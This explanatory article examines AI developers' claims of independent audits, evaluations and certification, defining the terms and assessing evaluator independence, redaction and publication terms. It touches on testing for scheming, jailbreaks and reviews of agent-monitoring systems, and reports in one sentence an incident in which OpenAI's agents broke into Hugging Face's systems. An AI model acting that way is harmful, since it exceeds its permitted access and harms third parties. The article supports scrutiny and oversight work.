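# Are AI Developers' Claims of Independent Audits and Safety Certification True?

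## What audits, evaluations and certificates are

Companies that build large AI models often have outsiders test them, and then mention the testing when they release or sell the models. The work can be a few days of questioning a model or a review of the company's own safety analysis. Companies describe it as testing, evaluation, red-teaming, auditing or certification. These terms have fairly fixed meanings for food producers, aircraft makers and listed companies, which have dealt with outside inspectors for generations. In AI the vocabulary is newer and people use it loosely.

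### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes definitions for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best in existence. The paper defines an *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses a property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as giving a model a set of virology problems and counting the right answers. It is a third-party evaluation if an organisation other than the developer does it. The narrower term *verification* means confirming whether one particular claim is true, such as a developer's claim about how much computing power it used in training.

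An *audit* is more demanding. A qualified party systematically examines a company's records, activities, technology and claims, and gathers enough evidence to assure others that the company's information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. The paper argues for more auditing, and many of its authors work for organisations that test AI or promote auditing, so its recommendations warrant some caution. But its definition of an audit is close to the one that older industries use.

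The older definition comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It adds that the auditor must have the requirements before the audit begins, which matters a good deal for AI. A tester who explores a model and reports whatever turns up may do very valuable work, but that work isn't an audit in this sense, because there were no set requirements for the model to meet.

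In the same vocabulary, an *attestation* is a formal statement, issued after the examination and based on a decision, that something has met specified requirements. *Certification* is an attestation by a third party. When the maker issues the statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains that testing doesn't include attestation. It produces information about whether an object meets requirements, which a certifier may later rely on. For example, a laboratory that measures a kettle and reports the figures hasn't certified it.

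ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms claims about past events and results already obtained, such as "the model scored 40% on this test." Validation applies to claims about a future use, and it confirms only that they are plausible, not that they are true. A claim like "the model is safe for schools" mostly calls for validation.

The first party in an examination is the maker, the second is the buyer or user, and the third is someone independent of the maker who has no interest in using the product. Under ISO/IEC's rule, an outside consultant who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. NIST points out in a presentation on secure software that a third party has no interest in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment.

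### Model, product and company

An outside examiner can look at an AI company's model, its product or its practices. The model is the trained network, stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. A product combines the model with standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, tools and settings. The combination that users actually use is called the deployed configuration. The company's practices include how it decides on releases, protects its weights and responds when something goes wrong.

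Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot to show what happens when an examiner looks at too little. If the electrical safety standard covers only the cord, the pot can pass and the buyer still knows nothing about the heating element. Brundage and colleagues call the equivalent mistake in AI an "abstraction error", in which someone examines a part correctly and then draws a conclusion about the whole.

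A finding about a model doesn't necessarily hold for a product built on it. A model may refuse harmful requests in a plain chat window yet help with harm once a developer builds it into an agent, a program that lets it use tools over many steps. A model with worrying abilities can also be part of a product whose filters and monitoring keep the risk low. If a developer switches on one new tool or relaxes one filter, the product may become easier or harder to misuse even though the model stays the same.

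An outsider can learn little about a company from a finding about its product. The public service may have good authentication, usage limits and abuse monitoring while the servers that hold the weights are poorly guarded. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

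Inferring a product's quality from its company's certification is no safer. Carnahan and Phelps describe management-system certification, in which auditors compare an organisation's written policies and procedures with a standard and check that the organisation follows them. A developer could earn such a certificate, for instance under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The auditors examine how the company runs itself, so somebody has to test the chatbot's answers separately.

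Even two models from the same developer need separate findings. Companies keep many models at once, including checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), previews for partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public version. The best-known model is the easiest to examine, and it may well be the best-behaved.

### How sure the examiner is

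*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that an examiner states in a conclusion. Auditors in other industries commonly offer two grades. *Limited* assurance means, roughly, that the examiner did a modest amount of checking and took much of the company's information on trust. *Reasonable* assurance, the higher grade, means that the examiner checked more things directly and is confident, though not certain. Brundage and colleagues extend these two grades into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

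Neither grade is a guarantee. Finance has a long-standing "expectations gap" between the public, which believes an audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who promise only reasonable assurance. According to the same paper, audits have a weak record of catching deliberate deception and do better with honest mistakes. A high grade also doesn't mean the findings are good, since an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

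### Who makes the claims and who relies on them

Developers make many of the claims themselves, in launch posts, on sales and security pages, and in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Some evaluators also publish their own, fuller accounts. Some system cards name the outside testers and describe their work, while others mention third parties only in general terms and leave out the methods. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment without naming the people or organisations involved.

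The readers with the most at stake in these statements are often the least able to check them. A company or public agency choosing a model rarely has the staff to test it in depth, so it relies on someone else's examination. Investors and insurers are in a similar position, and some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because they can't estimate the risk. Regulators need to know whether a developer keeps its commitments. Members of the public mostly see only the word "audited" or "certified." Polling that Brundage and colleagues cite finds that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to a company's assessment of itself, and research in several industries suggests that auditing makes people more likely to believe a company's claims.

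All of this gives developers a commercial reason to claim outside scrutiny. A credible audit can help them win contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries. But where buyers can't tell a thorough examination from a superficial one, a careless developer can make much the same claim as a careful one for much less money.

### What outside testing usually consists of

Most evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

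OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements the company uses for external testing. In one, independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model. Such teams tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave some of them versions with fewer safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do, and let several read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

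The second arrangement is a methodology review, in which outsiders examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI retrained the model to be dangerous, as a malicious user might. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could repeat this experiment. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors, changed the retraining process in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest.

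The remaining arrangement is what OpenAI calls subject-matter expert probing. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model trained to answer any request. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores are useful expert evidence, but OpenAI used them in its own assessment and reached the overall conclusion itself.

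The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, distinguishes three purposes of outside work in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment (the first three rows below), robustness means testing the developer's safety claims by other methods (the next two), and supplementation means adding expertise or capacity to the developer's team.

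| Form of work | What the outsiders do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | Run the developer's tests again, often only those with surprising results or results near a danger threshold | Models vary from run to run, and the developer may be unable to share everything an exact repeat needs |
| Methodology review | Judge whether the tests measure the danger in question | Misses faults that appear only when someone runs the tests |
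| Holistic review | Follow the argument from test results to the conclusion about safety | Relies on documents, which describe the intended design and may not match the working system |
| Open-ended assessment | Apply methods of their own choosing | Quality varies, and few people combine testing skill with knowledge of the risk |
| Adversarial testing | Try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would | Depends on the testers' skill; attackers may find the worst methods only after release |
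| Supplementation | Design or run tests for the developer's internal team | Has less to do with checking the developer's safety claims |

The last row matters when reading a system card. If an outside biologist helps a developer write its biology tests, the developer can truthfully say that external experts took part, but nobody has checked its conclusions. The Forum says that sufficiently independent staff inside the company may also do the assessments in the open-ended row, which would be first-party work under ISO/IEC's definitions.

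Little of this amounts to an audit, and none of these forms has to end in a certificate. OpenAI uses the word "assessments", and the Forum's report expressly excludes broader AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. The closest example they found was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own model. They count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels. The typical engagement was much more limited. Most evaluators had only the access that any customer has, and even those with early access seldom got more than a few weeks and often only days. They examined the model at one point in time, and companies frequently updated their systems afterwards without letting outsiders re-examine them.

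### Why the subject became pressing in autumn 2026

For several years this was mostly a concern of specialists. It became a public concern after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers hadn't expected. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI responded by expanding their work with third-party evaluators. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced an embedded assessment, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have much the same access as employees. On 29 September executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

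An audit requires stated criteria and enough evidence to judge whether they are met, while an evaluation may consist of running a set of tests for four days and reporting the scores. Evaluators told NPR that their field has no standards for how they work with the companies they examine or for what their reports must include. Some have voluntarily adopted a list of minimum working conditions. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, said that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release, and that he expects the time pressure to get worse.

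## Working out what a claim says and implies

Most customers learn about an evaluator's report only from a sentence in a launch post or on a sales page, and that sentence may be just a few words long. Before looking for evidence, a reader has to work out what the sentence states and what else people will conclude from it.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives policymakers three questions to ask about a company's claim: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? The institute mainly had claims about capability in mind. A claim about outside scrutiny needs more questions, because it also concerns who did the work and their relationship with the developer. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, points out that an evaluation's results depend on many non-technical details of its context as well as on its methods.

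### The parts of a claim

A complete claim would include who examined the system, what they examined, which version, when, what criteria they used, what access they had, what they found, and who paid. Few claims include all of these details.

In early 2025 Holistic AI, a London firm that sells software for managing AI risks, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet soon after its release. It sent the model "jailbreaks" (prompts written to make a model ignore its rules) and questions on sensitive topics. Lazzaro (2025) reported the result for Fortune in *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, and the headline attributed it to "an independent audit".

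| Question | Why it matters | Answer for the Claude test |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined it? | A reader can look up a named evaluator's skills and interests | Holistic AI |
| What did they examine? | A finding about a model may not hold for a product or a company | The model's answers to 237 prompts |
| Which version? | Developers keep many versions and settings | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in "Thinking Mode", with a set limit on its output |
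| When? | The system may have changed since | Holistic AI dates its report 28 February 2025 |
| Against which criteria? | "Passed" means nothing unless the reader knows what would have counted as failing | "Predefined safety criteria", which Holistic AI didn't list; Lazzaro gives some examples of unsafe answers |
| With what access? | Evaluators can't find faults in things they can't see | Holistic AI describes sending prompts and classifying the answers, and mentions no deeper access |
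| With what result? | An examination can go badly | No unsafe answers |
| Who paid? | Payment can give the evaluator a reason to please the developer | Neither Holistic AI nor Lazzaro said |

The version audited and the date of the audit matter more for AI than for most products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Customers usually can't tell whether the model they are using is the one the evaluators saw. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a technical workshop, describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods.

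The wording of the Claude result became stronger as people repeated it. Holistic AI put a question mark after "The Most Secure Model Yet" in its title. In the text, it called Claude the most secure model it had tested so far in 2025 and compared it with only three others. Fortune dropped the question mark and the limit to Holistic AI's own tests. It also added the word "independent", which Holistic AI hadn't used in its write-up. Holistic AI then posted Fortune's headline on its website, where a customer could easily take it for outside confirmation that the firm was independent.

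Fortune hedged the headline with "suggests", and Lazzaro's article describes the prompts and warns that "security doesn't equal safety". The word "independent" may be accurate, but a reader can't confirm it from anything Fortune or Holistic AI published about the test.

### What each verb commits the speaker to

The verb in a claim does much of the work. Five common ones appear below, from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

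| Wording | What has to be true | What a reader may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| "shared with" | The outsiders received the model or document | They examined it and had no objections |
| "tested by" | The outsiders ran at least some tests | The tests were thorough and the model did well |
| "audited by" | Independent examiners compared the subject with criteria set beforehand, and had enough evidence to reach a conclusion | The conclusion was favourable and covered the whole product |
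| "certified by" | A certifier formally stated that the subject meets a named standard, for a given scope and period | The standard deals with the risk that worries the reader |
| "approved by" | Someone with the authority to refuse permission gave it | The approver personally checked everything |

The order reflects how much the speaker promises, which isn't the same as how much anyone learned. A customer may learn far more from a skilled team that tests a model for three months and publishes the model's failures than from a certificate for an irrelevant standard.

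Judging by what Holistic AI has published, "tested by" describes its Claude exercise better than "audited by". The firm sorted individual answers into safe and unsafe, but it didn't name a standard that the model as a whole had to meet. It routinely calls such tests "audits", including those of ChatGPT 4.5 and Grok-3 in its *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library*. Many people in the industry use the word this way, and they may not intend to mislead anyone, but a buyer who knows it from company accounts will expect more than a set of prompts.

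Loose wording can also hurt developers. In 2025, IBTimes UK said in *ChatGPT Not Safe?* that leading AI companies had failed a "safety audit". It was describing the AI Safety Index, which is run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. For the index, a panel of experts assesses companies' safety practices. Such an assessment can be well founded, but readers who see "audit" will probably assume that somebody inspected the companies' records.

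"Approved by" seldom describes an evaluator's work accurately. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can inform rounds of testing and fixing, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. Evaluators who can't stop a launch haven't approved it, even if they were satisfied with what they saw.

The White House accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both auditing and evaluating, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a firm to run some tests, though many people will remember it as a promise of audits.

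OpenAI made a good "tested by" statement when it wrote that it had run its own internal evaluations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Readers learn from this who ran the tests, whose tests they were and which models were tested. They can also see that the tester was a commercial rival and take that into account.

### Four faults

A claim may be plainly false, as when a developer writes that it "is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" but has only applied for certification. A reader can expose this kind of falsehood fairly easily by asking for the certificate, which may be one reason for careful companies to avoid it.

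A true sentence that leads people to believe something false is harder to deal with. A developer might write "a government institute tested our model before launch" when the institute had reported breaking the model's safeguards within hours. Most customers would assume that the institute was satisfied. Stanford HAI describes a related problem with GPQA, a respected test of difficult science questions, which people often cite to support inflated claims about AI "reasoning". The score can be correct even if the model lacks the broad ability that readers infer from it.

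A half-truth reports a real result but omits a limit that determines how much the result shows. For example, a developer might write that "outside experts got no dangerous biological information from the model" without saying that the experts used a version with all its filters on, and that the developer sells another version without them. The reassuring result holds only for the filtered version. Half-truths and false implications often overlap, since leaving something out is a common way to create a false impression. Readers can find half-truths by asking under what conditions the reported result holds, and false implications by asking what they have assumed that the developer never wrote.

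Finally, a claim may be too vague for anyone to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' published safety policies, criticises commitments so vague that outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept them. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" would have this problem, because the developer can call almost anything appropriate.

A specific claim can be just as hard to check if the developer doesn't explain its reasoning. The blog post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* complains that OpenAI gave no justification for saying its models don't meaningfully help novices create biological threats. The post's author admits to picking bad examples, and the complaint concerned the model cards of the time. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and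 Anthropic publish results in which their models often seem strong at dangerous tasks, and usually don't explain why such results indicate safety. Without that explanation, an outsider can read all the results and still be unable to judge the conclusion.

These four faults are a reader's categories and not the legal test of deception, which depends on what a statement leads customers to believe.

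### An invented claim to take apart

A hypothetical developer sells an AI assistant that its sales page describes as "independently audited and certified safe". The developer paid an outside evaluator under a contract that lets the developer edit the report before publication. The evaluator had ten working days to test a pre-release version of the model through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. It sent 300 harmful prompts and recorded no failures. The developer also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI. Six weeks after launch, the developer updated the model and let the assistant browse the web, but didn't change the sales page.

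| Fact | Words it bears on | What a reader needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer paid the evaluator and could edit its report | "independently" | Whether the evaluator could have published an unwelcome finding |
| The evaluator had ten working days of API access | "audited" | Whether it could gather enough evidence for an audit |
| It tested a pre-release version | "audited", "safe" | How that version differed from the product on sale |
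| It recorded no failures on 300 harmful prompts | "audited", "safe" | What counted as a failure, and how far the result extends beyond those prompts |
| The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | "certified", "certified safe" | What the certifier examined, and whether it reached any conclusion about the product's safety |
| The developer later updated the model and added web browsing | The whole phrase | Whether the earlier findings still apply |

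The phrase leaves most of the eight questions unanswered. It doesn't name the evaluator, the certifier or the standard, or give a version or date. The evaluator tested a model, while the certifier looked at how a company runs itself, but the phrase joins the two with "and", so a customer will probably think both concerned the same thing.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive safety claims from normative ones. Calling a model "certified safe" is normative in itself. "The model gave no harmful answer to 300 prompts" is descriptive, since it only reports what happened. It becomes normative when somebody uses it to argue that the model is fit for release, falls below a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards.

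A normative claim needs more evidence, because the reader has to judge an argument as well as a result. If a developer says an outside team found no worrying ability, Vishwarupe and colleagues would want to see how the team tested, what the tests covered, and where the threshold for concern lay and why. They write that developers almost never publish the method or the reasons for the threshold. Their paper argues for stricter rules at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but the distinction is useful whatever one thinks of those rules. For example, a reader could check a record of the 300 answers for harmful ones and still not know whether the assistant is safe.

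### How many claims can a reader check?

In 2020, well before the current interest in audits, *Toward Trustworthy AI* argued that AI developers had to move beyond statements of principle and make "verifiable claims" that others could hold them to. Two studies from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning give some idea of how far developers still are from doing so.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury collected 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and asked whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. The study judged reproducibility with a six-field rubric. Only 21% of the claims, about 13 of the 61, were directly verifiable. The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting where the evaluation took place.

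Better writing could easily fix the first two of these failures, at least where the details aren't sensitive. Lack of access is harder to fix. A developer may have good reasons to keep a set of bioweapons questions private, for instance, and then outsiders can't repeat the test, however clearly the developer describes it.

The 21% figure isn't very precise. Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and a different rubric might have produced a different number. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. A claim that an evaluator confirmed with confidential access could also fail the study's test if the developer published too little for anyone else to check.

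Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a more lenient scale. It graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. It rated 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Of the safety claims, only 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both, most claims lacked the support the researcher was looking for.

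If a developer reports a score without the test questions, readers don't know whether the score is right, but the missing questions aren't evidence that it's wrong. Missing details like these therefore don't show that most of the claims are false. Estimating how often developers' statements are untrue requires checking them against the facts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has done this check for benchmark scores. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's reported score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, with the score from its own runs. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

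Epoch's result is reassuring about these scores, with some limits. Its measurements had standard errors of roughly two to three percentage points, so the comparison would not have detected an exaggeration of a few points. Six of the eight reported scores were slightly higher than Epoch's, which may well be due to chance. One of the eight, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result the company had endorsed. All the models date from 2023 to 2025.

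More importantly, a GPQA score is a descriptive claim that outsiders can check by obtaining the questions and running the test themselves. Developers know this, so they risk some embarrassment if they inflate a score. They risk less with a statement such as "external experts found the safeguards adequate" if they keep the experts' methods private. Epoch's comparison is therefore good evidence against assuming that developers routinely invent numbers, but it is weak evidence about whether their safety claims are true.

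Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, carefully distinguishes unsupported claims from false ones. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, then say that the smaller version performs about as well as the original. Singh examined 16 such claims and found no case where the developer had stated in advance how big a difference would still count as "about as well". Five of the claims came with too little information for any numerical assessment. Singh calls none of the 16 false, because the audit was about whether the published evidence was sufficient.

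A buyer can treat an uncheckable safety claim the same way, giving it little weight without accusing anyone of lying. The developer is usually the one who could supply the evidence. *Don't Trust the Process*, a paper on verification and accountability, notes that outsiders' limited access makes it easier for companies to misrepresent how well their systems perform. So it's reasonable to ask for more evidence before relying on the claim, and to keep asking if the stakes are high.

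### Can a short sentence be accurate?

A developer might object that this asks too much of a sales page, because a short sentence can't include every detail of a test, such as the version, dates, criteria and access. If every omission counted as a fault, no company could mention outside testing.

A sentence needs only the qualifications that would change what a reasonable reader concludes. The objection is right that a headline can't contain a whole report, and a developer can leave out details such as the evaluator's address without misleading anyone. But readers could be misled if the developer leaves out whether the evaluator tested the product now on sale.

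Developers can also claim less, usually without using more words, by writing "tested by" instead of "audited by". Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend something similar for evidence that is too dangerous to show even to confidential reviewers. A research paper could still mention the work, but it would have to reduce the claim to what the restricted evidence can support, and couldn't use the work to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that any paper making safety claims about frontier models list each claim with its scope and the material needed to check it. A company could link to a similar list from its sales page.

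Singh's proposed standard for compression claims shows how little space the details can take. It has five lines: state the margin that counts as equivalent, test against it, report how often the two models differ on individual questions, compare the number of questions used with the number needed, and release the individual answers. Singh applies it to two compressed versions of one model, which scored 74.28% and 73.70% on the same 1,000 maths questions. Usually only the scores would be reported, and the versions would look almost interchangeable. Under the standard, the report would also include that one version was right and the other wrong on 17.66% of the questions, and that the test would have needed 2,730 questions to support a claim of equivalence within two points. All of this came from the same test except the margin, which somebody has to choose.

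Safety is harder to summarise than a difference between two scores, and five lines won't always be enough. Some customers will read only the headline or badge, so linked details can explain a short claim but can't correct a wrong impression it gives those customers. If a developer can't write a short version that is fair to them, it can leave off the badge and publish the longer account, or reduce the invented claim to a plain statement of who tested what.

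## Checking the evaluator's independence

The invented developer says its assistant was "independently" audited, and most customers will take this to mean that the evaluator was free to publish unfavorable findings. An outside firm might not have that freedom. To find out, a reader can ask who chose and pays the evaluator, who sets its methods, who approves its report, who can redact it, and whether readers are told about any redactions.

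Labels such as "third-party" don't establish how independent an evaluator is, because sources use them differently. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, places evaluations on a spectrum of independence and calls contracted evaluators "second-party". Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a contracted firm would be a first party if it worked under the developer's control, and a system card might well call the same firm a third party.

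### Who chose the evaluator, and who pays it?

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, and that experts see this as a threat to independence. An evaluator picked by the developer can still be honest. But the developer can avoid firms with a record of awkward findings, and firms that want more work know this. An evaluation can still be called independent if the evaluator has little else to gain from the developer and the developer discloses that it chose the evaluator.

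Sometimes the evaluator has something else to gain. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, for the embedded assessment it announced in September 2026. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a major expansion of its commercial partnership with Accenture. The two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and Accenture would have a practice built around Claude. Faculty's parent company therefore has a stake in how well Claude sells.

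A customer would probably want to know about the partnership before relying on the word "independent", and Anthropic could mention it in one sentence. The partnership isn't evidence that Faculty would soften a finding, though. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

An evaluator's independence is easier to check when developers don't pay it. According to the *Featured Research* page on METR's website, the non-profit accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR also announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can manage without developers' fees.

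An unpaid evaluator still depends on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so. A developer that dislikes a report can decide not to invite the evaluator back. Other things being equal, an unpaid evaluator has a better claim to be called independent than a paid one, but it may still have a lot to lose by displeasing a developer.

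### Who sets the methods?

An independent evaluator that runs the developer's tests on the developer's instructions may catch mistakes, but it does not decide what counts as a failure. For the evaluation itself to be independent, the evaluator has to choose the questions and the scoring.

Evaluators are often only partly independent of the developer. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it used its own suite of software tasks, but OpenAI supplied access to the model, a setup guide for outside assessors and answers to a questionnaire. METR therefore relied on OpenAI for some of its other evidence.

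A developer that has seen the test questions can also prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that guards against this. Three researchers at Google DeepMind write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity evaluations and evaluations by government bodies. They work for the developer, but their statement is specific enough that the evaluator could contradict it if it were untrue.

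### Who approves the report, and who can redact it?

METR opened its post on GPT-5.6 Sol with a "note on independence". METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post.

METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was a check for confidential material and intellectual property, and that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. METR was free to publish anything that rested only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

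METR says that OpenAI didn't interfere with the conclusions of this particular post, which is reassuring. The arrangement is less reassuring, because it relied on an informal understanding that either side could have broken. If OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, the public might never have known. METR called its work an "independent external evaluation", which is fair with the note attached. A developer that repeated those words in a launch post without the note would be claiming more than METR did.

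METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report covers the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said they "had no editorial control".

That month METR also published two versions of a review, which lets readers see the effect of revisions. The review (METR, 2026) covers a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. The original version assesses the section as METR first received it, and the other takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Both have an appendix on the review process and the differences between the versions, and METR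 recommends that readers use the original.

A reader can compare the two and see how METR's opinion changed along with Anthropic's text. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the evaluators hadn't reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave some non-public evidence out of its report.

A pilot at OpenAI that summer had tighter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't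 independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Under these terms, if the summary doesn't mention a subject, readers can't tell whether the evaluators had nothing to report or OpenAI removed their findings. Separately, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired the faults affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. If OpenAI wrote that outside experts had tested its monitoring and that it had fixed the problems, only the first claim would have the experts' backing.

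Comments on a draft can influence a report even if the developer redacts very little. In August 2026 METR and Redwood published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. According to Reuters, the evaluators also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions.

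METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted that a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Readers could not detect this kind of pressure from a contract. The evaluators deserve credit for disclosing it, and other evaluators probably feel it too.

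| Evaluation | What the developer could do to the public text | What the evaluators told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold non-public evidence, with no editorial control | The companies' powers over the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Withhold approval, and block conclusions that depended on non-public information | OpenAI's powers, and that its review changed no conclusions |
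| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a summary | That OpenAI could redact, though they couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact non-public information and comment on the draft | What kinds of edits they made after OpenAI's comments |

A developer can redact confidential details and still call an evaluation "independent" if the evaluator can say that something is missing and whether it matters. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research has roughly these terms in a programme OpenAI began in November 2026. An evaluation is harder to call independent if the developer has the right to approve the whole text, so a developer with that right should tell readers, as METR did.

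The invented developer can edit its evaluator's report, and its contract doesn't limit the edits to confidential material. It could delete a failed test and still present the report as the evaluator's own. Even if it never changed a word, "independently" would mislead customers, because they would assume the evaluator had the final say over the report's contents. The developer could accurately write that it hired an outside firm to test the model.

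### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported that, as recently as 5 October, both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and described negotiating positions, which can be stricter than the final terms.

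Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learn how its models work and the two sides build a working relationship.

METR appears to belong to the first group. It published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, and two more on 20 October and 5 November 2026. Faculty looks more like a new firm, though Reuters didn't say how Anthropic classes it. Anthropic had said in September that the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still undecided. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it will have the right to approve reports by the first evaluator it chose for embedded work. The same launch post could then truthfully say that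 METR controls its conclusions, but would need to qualify that claim for Faculty.

OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose this in their summer pilot, so either the pilot was an exception or OpenAI's practice has changed since.

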